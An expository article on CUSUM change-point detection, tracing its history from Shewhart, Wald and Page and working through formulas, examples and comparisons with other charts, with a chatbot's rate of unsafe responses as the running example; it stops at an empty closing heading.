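# CUSUM change-point detection for spotting sustained shifts in safety signals

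## What it means to watch a stream for a lasting change

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a statistical method for detecting when a series of measurements has begun to behave differently. It takes the measurements one at a time and keeps a running total of how far they deviate from normal. The total stays near zero when small deviations cancel out, but rises when they persist in the same direction, and the method raises an alarm once the total passes a set level. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published it in 1954 for use in factory inspection. It belongs to a field called change-point detection, or quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) lists uses for the field's methods, including detecting failing machines, the onset of epidemics and break-ins to computer networks.

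Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a large language model. Every day it draws 500 of the chatbot's responses at random and passes them through a classifier that marks each one as safe or unsafe. The classifier normally flags 2% of them. Then something changes, perhaps an update to the model, and the share rises to 4% and stays there. No one could detect this from a single response, because the unsafe responses look just like the earlier ones and are only more frequent.

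### The vocabulary, on this example

The *stream* is the series of marks, safe or unsafe, in the order in which they arrive. The *baseline* is how the stream behaves when nothing is wrong, here with unsafe marks at a rate of 2%. Even when that rate is steady, about one in seven batches of 100 responses will contain four or more unsafe marks by chance. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, made the same point with handwriting. If you write the letter *a* repeatedly, trying to make every copy alike, the copies will still vary, but within a range that marks them as yours. Shewhart called a phenomenon "controlled" when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary, and a baseline is a prediction of that kind.

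The *change point* is the moment the stream stops following the baseline. Nobody watching knows in advance when or whether it will come. A *sustained shift* is a change that persists, like the move from 2% to 4%. If one user spends an afternoon provoking the chatbot, gets ten unsafe responses in a row and leaves, the rate falls back to 2%. There has been no sustained shift, although the burst may well set off an alarm.

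An alarm that comes before any change is a *false alarm*. Every useful detector produces some, so the practical measure is how far apart they are. The *average run length to false alarm*, or *ARL0*, is the mean number of measurements until an alarm when nothing has changed. *Detection delay* is the number of measurements between the change point and the alarm. Both count measurements, so their length in time depends on the sampling rate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues, gives the example of a 60-sample delay, which lasts two months with daily sampling and one second at 60 samples per second.

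### Why fewer false alarms mean a longer delay

Suppose the company used a crude rule that raised an alarm whenever the day's flag count reached some limit. At 2% the average day has 10 flags, and at 4% it has 20. The table shows the results for four limits, assuming that responses are independent and that the shift begins at the start of a day.

| Alarm when the day's flags reach | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean time to detect a rise to 4% |
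|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 days (6,100 responses) | 1.1 days (560 responses) |
| 18 | 75 days (37,000 responses) | 1.4 days (710 responses) |
| 20 | 320 days (160,000 responses) | 1.9 days (940 responses) |
| 22 | 1,650 days (825,000 responses) | 2.8 days (1,410 responses) |

A low limit catches the shift almost at once but raises a false alarm about every twelve days. With a high limit, false alarms are years apart, but the shift takes longer to catch because many days at 4% produce fewer than 22 flags. In *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011) write that the desire for speed makes the watcher "trigger-happy", and they treat the balance between delay and false alarms as the essence of the problem. The usual approach is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable and then look for the shortest delay.

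ARL0 is also only an average. With the limit at 20, a false alarm comes once in 320 days on average, but there is still about a 9% chance of one in the first 30 days.

A better detector can shorten the delay for a given ARL0, but raising ARL0 still lengthens it. Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, proved a theorem in 1971 that explains why. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) present it in *Beyond boundaries*, even the best possible detector has a worst-case average delay that grows with the logarithm of ARL0, divided by a number for how much information one measurement carries about the change. For a move from 2% to 4%, that number is only about 0.0079, because a single mark of safe or unsafe is weak evidence. Each tenfold increase in ARL0 therefore adds roughly 290 responses to the delay. The theorem gives this rate of increase, not the total delay, and it holds strictly only as ARL0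 becomes very long, but it's still a useful yardstick for the table. Raising the daily count's limit from 15 to 20 adds delay at about the theorem's rate. Raising it from 20 to 22 adds some 470 responses for a fivefold gain in ARL0, compared with about 200 at the theorem's rate.

The survey by Xie and colleagues illustrates the same tradeoff with CUSUM itself. They generated random measurements from a bell curve and, at measurement 500, shifted the mean by a tenth of the spread, which is far too little to see in a plot of the data. With the alarm level at 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 measurements later. With the level at 1, it gave a false alarm at measurement 112. The 60-measurement delay is weak evidence of how CUSUM usually performs, because it comes from a single run and delay depends on chance as well as design. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift of the same size at the same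 point with a different detector, which took about 500 measurements to detect it, also in a single run.

### Where the method came from

The idea of an automatic alarm on a stream of measurements is about a century old. In 1924, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed what is now called a Shewhart chart. Users plot each measurement as it arrives and investigate any that falls outside fixed limits, commonly three standard deviations from the mean. The daily count above, with its limit at 20, is in effect such a chart, because three standard deviations above the mean of 10 is 19.4. Each point is compared with the limits separately, which Veeravalli and Banerjee note keeps the method simple but causes long delays in detecting small changes.

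The second ingredient, sequential testing, dates from the Second World War. A US Navy captain complained to the statistician Allen Wallis that ordnance tests wasted ammunition. He said a seasoned officer could often tell after a few hundred rounds which of two methods was better, but the experiment's design required firing to continue. Wallis and Milton Friedman could not solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald. His solution, published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), was to check the evidence after every observation and stop as soon as it favoured one hypothesis strongly enough.

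Wald's test stops once it reaches a conclusion, but a production line needs continued monitoring because it can run well for months and then go wrong. Page's 1954 *Biometrika* paper, "Continuous Inspection Schemes", described a scheme that keeps a running tally like Wald's but resets it to zero and continues monitoring when the evidence suggests that all is well. Page also introduced the average run length, which is the average number of items inspected before the scheme raises an alarm. It measures the expense of false alarms when quality is good, and the delay in detection, and so the amount of scrap produced before anyone acts, when quality is bad from the first item.

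Bartroff and Tartakovsky think the second use is too narrow, since a real change can come at any time. But no detector gives the shortest delay for every possible change point at a given ARL0. Lorden therefore judged detectors by their worst-case delay and showed that, by this standard, CUSUM is the best possible as false alarms become very rare. Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is the best at any ARL0. Page had not claimed that CUSUM was optimal. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, he and Shewhart wanted schemes that were easy to run and worked well. The proofs also assume exact knowledge of how the measurements behave before and after the change, which the person setting up a monitor seldom has.

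### Deciding now, or looking back

Suppose an analyst reviews all 45,000 marks from the chatbot at the end of a quarter to find out whether the rate changed, and when. The monitor's task was similar but much harder, because the analyst has weeks of data on either side of any suspected date, while the monitor had no data after the latest response.

Statisticians call the monitor's task *online* detection and the analyst's *offline* or retrospective detection. Offline work is often *segmentation*, which means dividing a finished record into stretches that each behave consistently. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) covers methods for doing this. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) describes the aim of online detection as keeping the delay short. Offline work aims to test whether there was any change, estimate where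 it fell, and draw inferences about it. *Fast Sequence Segmentation using Log-Linear Models* (2019) notes that new data can move the boundaries drawn in an earlier segmentation. This does no harm when the purpose is to summarise the record, but an alarm is harder to revise once someone has responded to it.

Online and offline detection differ more in the task than in the software. *A novel changepoint detection algorithm* (2008) proposes one algorithm for both uses and argues that "online" mostly means fast enough to keep up with the data. In an evaluation, a method that finds nearly every change in a stored dataset may have needed a month of later data to find them, and an accuracy score alone will not show this. Someone choosing a monitor therefore needs to know its ARL0 (the average run length before a false alarm) and its detection delay.

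### What makes a signal a safety signal

A stream is a safety signal when a shift in it means that people or systems are coming to harm more often. Examples include complications after surgery, attack traffic on a network, errors by a model that helps to make decisions, and unsafe output from a chatbot. The mathematics does not depend on what the stream measures, so the same cumulative sum can track the thickness of steel sheet or the deaths in a hospital ward.

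Such streams tend to have a normal level above zero. Some patients die even under good doctors, and each death has its own explanation. This can hide a pattern for a long time, as it did with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients over many years. The encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test* reports that Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied Wald's test and showed how it could have helped to identify Shipman well before anyone did. They did this after the fact, knowing which doctor to look at, so their result is evidence that the signal was in the records, but weaker evidence that monitoring thousands of doctors would have led anyone to act on it.

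If the 500 sampled responses are one in a hundred of the chatbot's responses, a rise from 2% to 4% means about 1,000 more unsafe responses every day until somebody notices. False alarms take up staff time, and after enough of them people stop looking. Because the stream records what the classifier flags, a new version of the classifier could also double the rate even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

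### The question for a deployed language model

Most testing of language models looks at answers one by one. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), Yao Xie, a Georgia Tech statistician who co-wrote the 2021 survey, argues that once a model is in use, we should test whether the system's behavior has changed instead of whether each answer is good.

People query these systems repeatedly, adapt to earlier answers and feed those answers into later prompts. Xie therefore treats the interactions, each made up of a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows, as one long process in which the past affects what comes next. The method scores each interaction on something that matters, such as safety, calibration (whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right) or agreement with human corrections. It then estimates how the stream of scores behaves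 in a reference period and sets an alarm for lasting departures from that behavior. Xie cites Page's 1954 paper as part of the earlier work behind this approach.

Xie expects departures because so many things can change. The mix of prompts shifts as new users arrive. The developer updates the model or changes the policy on what it should refuse. The documents the model retrieves and the tools it calls also change. Any of these can alter the overall rate of refusals or unsafe responses, and Xie thinks such a change is better understood as a new regime than as a series of separate mistakes.

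This is a position paper, without experiments, and its argument about what to measure is convincing up to a point. Single interactions still have to be judged well, because every score in the stream rests on such a judgement and a longer stream doesn't correct bad ones. A monitor of rates also can't stop a single disastrous answer from going out. Nor can it detect a system that was bad from the start. If 2% unsafe is too many, a chatbot that holds steady at 2% will still never trigger the monitor, except by accident.

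Xie acknowledges that conversations may not fit the simplest model of a change, in which scores follow one fixed distribution before it and another after it. Each score may depend on the ones before, and behaviour may keep shifting after the change. She therefore suggests looking for a change in how the scores behave *given* their past, which is harder to estimate than a flat 2%.

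## Computing the CUSUM statistic

CUSUM takes one line of arithmetic per measurement, and the only thing to store between measurements is the running total. Let zₜ be the measurement at time t on a standard scale, which means subtracting the baseline mean and dividing by the baseline standard deviation. A normal day for the chatbot has 10 flags with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so a day with 14 flags has a z of 1.3. The running total C starts at zero, and each measurement updates it:

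Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The CUSUM statistic is Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), where Cₜ₋₁ is the total carried over from the previous measurement and zₜ − k is the increment. The reference value k is a fixed amount subtracted from every measurement zₜ. Taking the maximum with zero replaces any negative total with zero. The monitor raises an alarm the first time Cₜ ≥ h, where h is the alarm threshold.

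The z values average zero in baseline data, but chance deviations don't cancel exactly. Bourazas (2026) points out in *Statistical Process Control*, lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, that a plain sum of z values, without subtracting k, therefore wanders further from zero over time. Its standard deviation is 10 after 100 measurements and 100 after 10,000. Even with no change, the plain sum has nearly a two-in-three chance of passing 4 within the first 100 measurements. Subtracting k from each z value makes the average baseline increment −k. After the mean shifts up by δ standard deviations, the average increment becomes δ − k, so the total climbs steadily only if the shift is larger than k.

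### A worked example

This example uses k = 0.5 and h = 4. The first seven measurements below come from the baseline, and the mean shifts upward at the eighth.

| t | zₜ | zₜ − k | Cₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 8 (shift begins) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
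| 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 13 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 14 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.5 (alarm) |

The third measurement, 3.2, is a lone outlier. It raises the total to 2.7, and three ordinary measurements bring it back to zero. A Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations would have raised a false alarm at the outlier and then missed the shift, because no later measurement exceeds 1.8. CUSUM raises its alarm on the seventh measurement after the shift began.

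The total was last at zero at the seventh measurement. The usual estimate of the onset is the measurement right after the last zero. Here that is the eighth, which is when the shift actually began.

A single outlier can still trigger a CUSUM alarm. In this example, a measurement of 4.5 would trigger it from a total of zero, and the measurement of 3.2 would have triggered it if the total had already been 1.3.

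### Why the total stops at zero

Without the reset, the increments in the table add up to −3.0 by the seventh measurement and to only 1.5 by the fourteenth, well short of the threshold. A longer baseline period would delay the alarm even more. With k = 0.5, a thousand baseline measurements would take the sum to about −500. A shift of one standard deviation would then add only 0.5 per measurement on average, so the sum would need about another thousand measurements just to get back to zero.

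The same problem arises when surgeons' results are monitored with the variable life adjusted display (VLAD), a popular chart that plots the running sum of expected minus observed deaths and has no reset. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compare it with CUSUM and write that a VLAD can "build up credit" and then be a long way from its alarm limit when performance changes. In one of their simulations, the death rate was 10%, as expected, except that patients 94 to 99 all died. At patient 100, all 10,000 simulated CUSUMs were over their limit, compared with 32% of VLADs in an earlier simulation by other researchers.

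Six deaths in a row always push the CUSUM over its limit of 3.4, because each death adds 0.60 and the total can't start below zero. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reset, because the VLAD's limits also widen as patients accumulate. But another scenario is consistent with the reset explanation. When the death rate was 2% instead of the expected 1% from the first patient on, no surgeon had built up a good record beforehand, and the VLAD did better at first. At patient 25, 8% of VLADs and 1% of CUSUMs were over the limit. By patient 200, it was 21% of VLADs and 32% of CUSUMs.

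The total can start partway to the threshold instead of at zero, an option that *Formulas for Cumulative Sums*, part of the documentation for SAS's statistical software, calls a "headstart". Lucas and Crosier calculated in 1982 that a headstart has little effect when the stream follows the baseline but speeds up the alarm when the stream is off the baseline from the beginning.

### Where the increment comes from

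Subtracting a constant from z is one case of a more general rule. Suppose we know how probable each value of a measurement x is under the baseline, f₀(x), and how probable it is after the change, f₁(x). The general increment is the log-likelihood ratio:

log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

The log-likelihood ratio is positive when the measurement is more probable after the change than before, and negative when it is less probable. The probabilities of independent measurements multiply, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. All logarithms here are natural. The update is otherwise the same as before. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a recent review, still gives Page's procedure in this form.

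This increment has the drift that CUSUM requires without adjustment. Xie and colleagues explain that its average is negative before the change and positive after it, for any two distributions that differ. The average after the change is the information per measurement that the delay in Lorden's theorem depends on.

For a bell curve whose mean moves from 0 to δ while its spread stays at 1, f₀ is proportional to exp(−z²/2) and f₁ to exp(−(z − δ)²/2). Taking the logarithm of their ratio gives

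[z² − (z − δ)²] / 2 = δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

Dividing by δ gives z − δ/2, which is the increment from the start of the section with k = δ/2. The reference value for detecting a shift of one standard deviation is therefore 0.5. The baseline and shifted bell curves cross at k, halfway between their means, so a measurement above k is more probable under the shifted curve and one below k is more probable under the baseline.

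Dividing by δ also rescales the threshold, so a threshold of h on the z scale equals δ × h on the log-likelihood scale. Xie and colleagues simulated a shift of 0.1 with an alarm level of 2 on the log-likelihood scale, which corresponds to h = 20 on the z scale. Anyone who copies a threshold from a paper or software package has to check which scale it uses.

In the worked example δ is 1, so the two scales agree. A total of 4.5 means that the last seven measurements are about 90 times as probable if the mean rose by one standard deviation at the eighth measurement as they are if nothing changed. This doesn't mean the odds of a change are 90 to 1, because CUSUM uses the starting point that gives the strongest evidence, and a long enough baseline stream will produce a run like this by chance.

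The same method can detect changes other than a shift in the mean. For example, a chatbot's confidence scores might become more variable while their average stays the same. To detect an increase in standard deviation, Bourazas replaces z with z² and calculates the reference value from the standard deviations before and after the change. The reference value is 1.85 when the standard deviation doubles.

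### Yes-or-no measurements

The chatbot's CUSUM is designed to detect a rise in the flagged rate from 2% to 4%. A flagged response is twice as likely after the change, so it adds log(0.04/0.02) = 0.693. An unflagged response is slightly less likely after the change, so it adds log(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206. This calculation doesn't subtract a separate k, because the negative score for unflagged responses has the same effect.

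About 34 unflagged responses cancel one flag. At a 2% flag rate, there are on average 49 unflagged responses per flag, so the total drifts down by about 3.2 per day of 500 responses. At 4%, there are only 24 per flag, so the total drifts up by about 4.0 per day. The drift changes direction at a rate of 2.9%. If the true rate settled at 2.5%, the total would still drift down, and any alarm would require an unusually high number of flags by chance.

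The user who provokes ten unsafe responses in a row adds 6.9 to the total. If the total stays below the threshold, it takes about 1,100 ordinary responses, or a little over two days, to fall back. During that time, a smaller burst could set off the alarm.

The balance between the two scores depends heavily on how common the event is. In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) used the same formula to monitor hospitals in Bavaria and set the second rate at the smallest unacceptable failure rate. Two of their indicators appear below beside the chatbot. For the hospitals, the rate to detect is the one that doubles the odds of the event, one of several levels they tested.

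| Event | Baseline rate | Rate to detect | Event adds | Non-event subtracts | Non-events that cancel one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot response flagged as unsafe | 2% | 4% | 0.693 | 0.0206 | 34 |
| Small premature infant needs surgery for a severe bowel disease | 1.25% | 2.5% | 0.681 | 0.0124 | 55 |
| Hip-fracture patient waits over 24 hours for surgery | 19.2% | 32.2% | 0.517 | 0.176 | 3 |

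The effect of a single long wait for hip surgery on the CUSUM statistic fades after three prompt operations, while the effect of one operation on an infant lasts for dozens of cases.

Both hospital papers also describe a version for patients with different risks. It replaces the fixed baseline rate with each patient's expected probability of death, p, and tests for a change in the odds of death by a factor of R. A death adds log(R / (1 − p + Rp)), and a survival adds log(1 / (1 − p + Rp)). With R = 2, the death of a patient whose expected risk was 1% adds 0.68, while a death at an expected risk of 20% adds 0.51. The survival of the high-risk patient subtracts 0.18, compared with 0.01 for the low-risk one. The same adjustment would suit a chatbot if its operators could estimate the probability of an unsafe response from the prompt alone. Without it, an influx of difficult prompts would look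 like a change in the chatbot.

### Counts

Sometimes the stream is a count for each period, such as flags per day. If the events occur independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, its mean. For a rise in the mean from λ₀ to λ₁, a count of x has a log-likelihood ratio of

x × log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

Dividing each day's log-likelihood ratio by log(λ₁/λ₀) leaves x − k, where x is the day's flag count and k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (log λ₁ − log λ₀), the formula Bourazas gives. The total is then measured in flags. For a rise from 10 to 20 flags a day, k is 14.4, a little less than the midpoint of 15.

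Suppose the chatbot gets 17, 18, 16, 19 and 18 flags on five consecutive days. None of these counts reaches 20, the daily limit that served as a crude alarm rule. CUSUM adds 2.6, 3.6, 1.6, 4.6 and 3.6, bringing the total to about 16. This corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of 11, meaning the five counts are about 60,000 times more probable at an average of 20 flags a day than at 10.

Using daily counts delays alarms slightly compared with scoring each response, because the total changes only at the end of the day. The expected count also depends on how many responses the company samples. If it samples 800 one day instead of 500, 16 flags are normal, and k for that day should be 23.1. If k stayed at 14.4, heavier sampling would look like a safety problem. When the number of responses is known, Bourazas's binomial version accounts for it directly. For this chatbot, that amounts to a k of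 0.0289 per response.

### Wald's test, restarted

Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the same sum of log-likelihood ratios to decide between two fixed hypotheses, such as a flagged rate of 2% and one of 4%. The tester adds up the increments and stops when the sum reaches a boundary, accepting 4% at the upper one and 2% at the lower one. Boundaries of about 2.94 and −2.94, the logarithms of 19 and 1/19, keep the chance of error near 5% either way. Five flags within 30 responses are enough to reach the upper boundary, and 143 unflagged responses in a row reach the lower one. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

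Page's scheme adapts this test for ongoing monitoring. It raises the lower boundary to zero, where the sum starts. When the sum falls to that boundary, the scheme starts a new test instead of making a final decision.

The fourteen measurements in the worked example contain five such tests. Three of them last only one measurement (the first, second and seventh), because the sum starts at zero and the increment is negative. Another starts with the outlier, which is the third measurement, and ends at the sixth. The last test starts at the eighth measurement and reaches the upper boundary at the fourteenth.

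A test that can decide all is well from a single measurement would be badly designed if it were run only once. In monitoring, a wrong decision that all is well does little harm, because a new test begins with the next measurement.

### The lowest point so far

There is another way to calculate the same total, and it makes the onset estimate easier to understand. Let Sₜ be the plain sum of the increments with no reset, starting from S₀ = 0. Then

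Cₜ = Sₜ − min(S₀, S₁, …, Sₜ)

CUSUM equals the current sum minus its lowest value so far. When the sum reaches a new low, the difference is zero, just as it is after a reset. Otherwise the lowest value stays the same, and the difference changes by the same amount as the sum. In the worked example, the plain sum reaches its minimum of −3.0 on the seventh measurement and is 1.5 on the fourteenth, so CUSUM is then 1.5 − (−3.0) = 4.5. *CUSUM and Change Detection*, online teaching material hosted by the Technical University of Berlin, describes the running minimum as a "restart clock" for Wald's test.

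Before a change the plain sum tends to fall, and after it the sum tends to rise, so its lowest point should lie close to the change. Veeravalli and Banerjee also derive the formula by adding up the log-likelihood ratios from each possible starting point of the change to the present and keeping the largest total. The starting point with the largest total is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the onset, the one that makes the data most probable. It is also the measurement right after the CUSUM statistic was last zero. The related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all the starting points instead of keeping only the largest.

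Trying other starting points in the worked example shows how uncertain the estimate is. A start at the eighth measurement gives 4.5, one at the seventh gives 4.2, and one at the ninth gives 3.8. The data are therefore only 1.3 times as probable with a start at the eighth as with a start at the seventh, and twice as probable as with a start at the ninth. The estimate is correct here, but fourteen measurements are too few to rule out a start one measurement earlier or later.

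Estimating the onset from the last zero of the CUSUM statistic can easily give a date that is too early. In an example from Bourazas's slides, the mean rises by a fifth of a standard deviation at the eleventh of twenty groups of measurements. With k = 0.25 and h = 5.597, CUSUM raises the alarm at the thirteenth group. The last zero before the alarm is at the seventh group, which puts the onset at the eighth, three groups too early. The eighth, ninth and tenth groups were above k by chance, so the statistic was already rising when the real shift began.

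The estimate can also be late. After a shift of one standard deviation, nearly a third of measurements still fall below 0.5. If the ninth measurement in the worked example had been −0.3 instead of 0.7, the total would have dropped back to zero, and the estimated onset would have moved to the tenth. A false alarm also produces an estimated onset, even though no change occurred. Someone looking for the cause of an alarm should start from the estimated date and search both before and after it.

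Some software plots totals that go below zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a variant that resets the carried-over total instead of the new one:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁) + increment

This version of the CUSUM statistic can be negative, but it crosses any positive threshold at the same time as the usual version. The last value at or below zero can be used to date the onset.

### Watching for rises and falls

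The recursion so far detects only upward shifts. A fall in the flagged rate may be good news, but it may also mean that the classifier has stopped recognising unsafe responses. To catch it, the monitor needs a second total that grows when measurements are low:

Lₜ = max(0, Lₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

The monitor computes both totals from the same stream and raises an alarm when either reaches h. In the worked example, the lower total peaks at 0.9 at the sixth measurement. Some authors, including Bourazas, keep the lower total negative and raise the alarm when it falls below −h, which gives the same alarms. If the baseline is symmetrical, a two-sided monitor has half the ARL0 of a one-sided monitor with the same k and h, because either total can produce a false alarm.

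With yes-or-no data, the lower total needs its own target rate. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, uses separate log-likelihood ratio scores for worsening and improving care. Reversing the signs of the 2%-to-4% increments would not produce the lower total, because those increments compare the baseline only with a higher rate. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a flag subtracts 0.693 and an unflagged response adds log(0.99/0.98), or about 0.0102, so one flag cancels about 68 unflagged responses. Each response provides less than half as much information about this change as about a rise to 4%, so a halving of the rate takes much longer to detect than a doubling.

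## Deciding when CUSUM is the right detector

CUSUM suits sustained shifts that are small compared with the scatter of individual measurements. After a shift of δ standard deviations, each measurement adds δ − k to the total on average, so n measurements add about n(δ − k), while the random scatter in that sum grows only with √n. With δ = 1 and k = 0.5, four measurements add 2 on average with a standard deviation of 2, which is hard to tell from chance. Sixteen add 8 with a standard deviation of 4, and a hundred add 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

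By contrast, on a Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations, each measurement after the same shift has a 2.3% chance of raising the alarm, whether it is the first or the hundredth.

An isolated outlier, like the 3.2 in the worked example, adds to the CUSUM total only once, and its contribution is usually gone within five or six baseline measurements.

### Guarding against a single extreme value

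This tolerance has a limit, because a single value of h + k or more raises the alarm even when the total starts from zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 4.77, the setting for the comparisons below, that threshold is 5.27. If the data follow a bell curve, only about one measurement in 15 million lies that far above the mean. Real data often have heavier tails. If they followed a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, about one in 720 would lie that far above the mean and as many that far below it. Lone outliers would then trigger a two-sided monitor about every 360 measurements.

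One remedy is to cap the measurements. If the monitor treats every z above 3 as 3, a single value can add at most 2.5, and an alarm from zero needs at least two high values. The cap has very little effect on the detection of small shifts. After a shift of one standard deviation, it lowers the average increment from 0.50 to 0.49. It has more effect on the detection of large shifts, because the monitor can no longer raise an alarm on the first measurement, however extreme.

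Another remedy is a two-in-a-row rule. The monitor leaves out a lone value beyond some outlier limit, say four standard deviations, but raises an alarm if the next value is also beyond it. If one measurement in a thousand is a spurious outlier and these outliers occur independently, two in a row occur about once in a million measurements. The rule does not protect against runs of extreme values caused by a faulty sensor or a persistent user.

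*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) takes a more formal approach, starting from a range of possible distributions before and after the change instead of one of each. It picks the least favourable pair and runs an ordinary CUSUM on their log-likelihood ratio. This detects the change more slowly than a CUSUM designed for the true distributions would.

The chatbot's safe-or-unsafe marks need none of this, because no single response can add more than 0.693.

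### CUSUM and the Shewhart chart at the same ARL0

A comparison of detectors means little unless they raise false alarms equally often. Each detector in the table therefore has an ARL0 of about 370, the value for a Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits on normally distributed data. The table gives the average number of measurements to an alarm when the shift is present from the start. The last column is for a Shewhart chart on the averages of successive batches of ten measurements.

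| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart, single measurements | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4.77 | Shewhart chart, batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 155 | 35 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 9.9 | 12 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 10 |

The Shewhart figures follow from the bell curve, and the CUSUM figures are standard approximations. Readers who want figures for their own settings can use Sven Knoth's *spc* package for R (2024), which calculates run lengths for CUSUM and several alternatives.

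CUSUM needs less than a quarter as many measurements as the ordinary Shewhart chart to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, but only because this CUSUM is tuned for smaller shifts. With k = 1.5 and h = 1.61, CUSUM has the same ARL0 and detects a shift of three standard deviations in about 1.7 measurements.

Batching recovers most of CUSUM's advantage for small shifts, but a batch chart can't raise an alarm until a batch is complete. The table also overstates the batch chart's performance because it assumes the shift starts at the beginning of a batch.

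The chatbot's daily count is also a batch chart. With its limit at 20 flags, the count takes 940 responses to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. A CUSUM that scores every response takes about 750 with the same ARL0 of 160,000 responses. With the limit at 22, the count takes 1,410 responses, and a CUSUM matched to the count's ARL0 at that limit takes about 950. The CUSUM is faster in both cases, but its advantage is much smaller than over a chart of single measurements, so a team that already has a well-chosen daily count may reasonably keep it.

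### Running both at once

A monitor can run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart on the same stream and raise an alarm when either does. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, trace this combination to a 1982 paper by Lucas.

The Shewhart limits should be wider than usual, because the Shewhart chart adds its own false alarms to those from CUSUM. With limits at 3.5 standard deviations, it adds only about one every 2,150 measurements. Raising the CUSUM threshold from 4.77 to about 4.95 brings the combined ARL0 back to 370 and delays detection of a shift of one standard deviation by about a third of a measurement. In return, a shift of four standard deviations has a 69% chance of triggering an alarm on its first measurement, compared with 10% for CUSUM alone.

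Adding Shewhart limits to CUSUM also makes the monitor more sensitive to lone outliers, while capping makes it less sensitive. Capping makes sense for streams where an extreme value usually means a logging error, and Shewhart limits make sense where it may mean that something has broken.

### Weighted averages and sliding windows

CUSUM's closest rival is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. It updates an average E with each measurement:

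Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.1, the newest measurement has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the next 8.1%, and so on. The monitor raises an alarm when E moves too far from zero in either direction. For an ARL0 of 370, the limit is about 0.62. A one-sigma shift then takes about ten measurements to detect, the same as with CUSUM.

*An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) describes both CUSUM and EWMA as designed for small persistent changes, and notes that EWMA needs only one statistic to detect both rises and falls. EWMA also gives a running estimate of the current level, which is easier to explain to colleagues than a CUSUM total. With this λ, EWMA is slightly less sensitive to outliers, since a single value must reach about 6.2 to trigger an alarm when the statistic starts at zero.

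The main weakness of an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is inertia. If the EWMA is near its lower limit when the mean shifts up by one standard deviation, it would take about 14 measurements to reach the upper limit without further noise, compared with about nine from zero. CUSUM's upward total can't fall below zero, so it never has this extra distance to cover.

A sliding window gives equal weight to the last w measurements and none to anything older. Knoth and colleagues report that such moving-average charts are less sensitive to small shifts than EWMA or CUSUM. It is also hard to choose w, because the right length depends on the size of the shift. A window of ten suits a one-sigma shift, because the average of ten measurements lies 3.2 standard errors above normal. For a 0.3-sigma shift, reaching three standard errors takes a window of 100, which would be slow to react to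 larger shifts. CUSUM avoids the choice because it in effect checks every window that ends at the latest measurement.

Windows do become useful when measurements depend on one another. The simple CUSUM update then generally fails, and the monitor has to recalculate the evidence for each possible starting point of the shift. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician Tze Leung Lai's work, describes his 1998 solution, which searches only starting points within a recent window. Lai proved that, as false alarms become rare, this adds no detection delay to first order if the window is at least about as long as the expected delay.

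Many published methods feed one of these statistics into another, for example an EWMA into a CUSUM. Knoth and colleagues examined five such compound charts and found no benefit from the added complexity. They also found no benefit from adding "run rules" (extra alarms for suspicious patterns of points) to a CUSUM.

Their main complaint is that most comparisons of these methods start the shift at the first measurement, which favours charts that give old data too much weight. The progressive mean chart, which averages everything since monitoring began, is an extreme case. It does well if the shift is there from the start, but after 500 baseline measurements, ten measurements with a one-sigma shift move the average by only 0.02 sigma, less than half its standard deviation. Evaluations of a new detector should therefore include shifts that start late.

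### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

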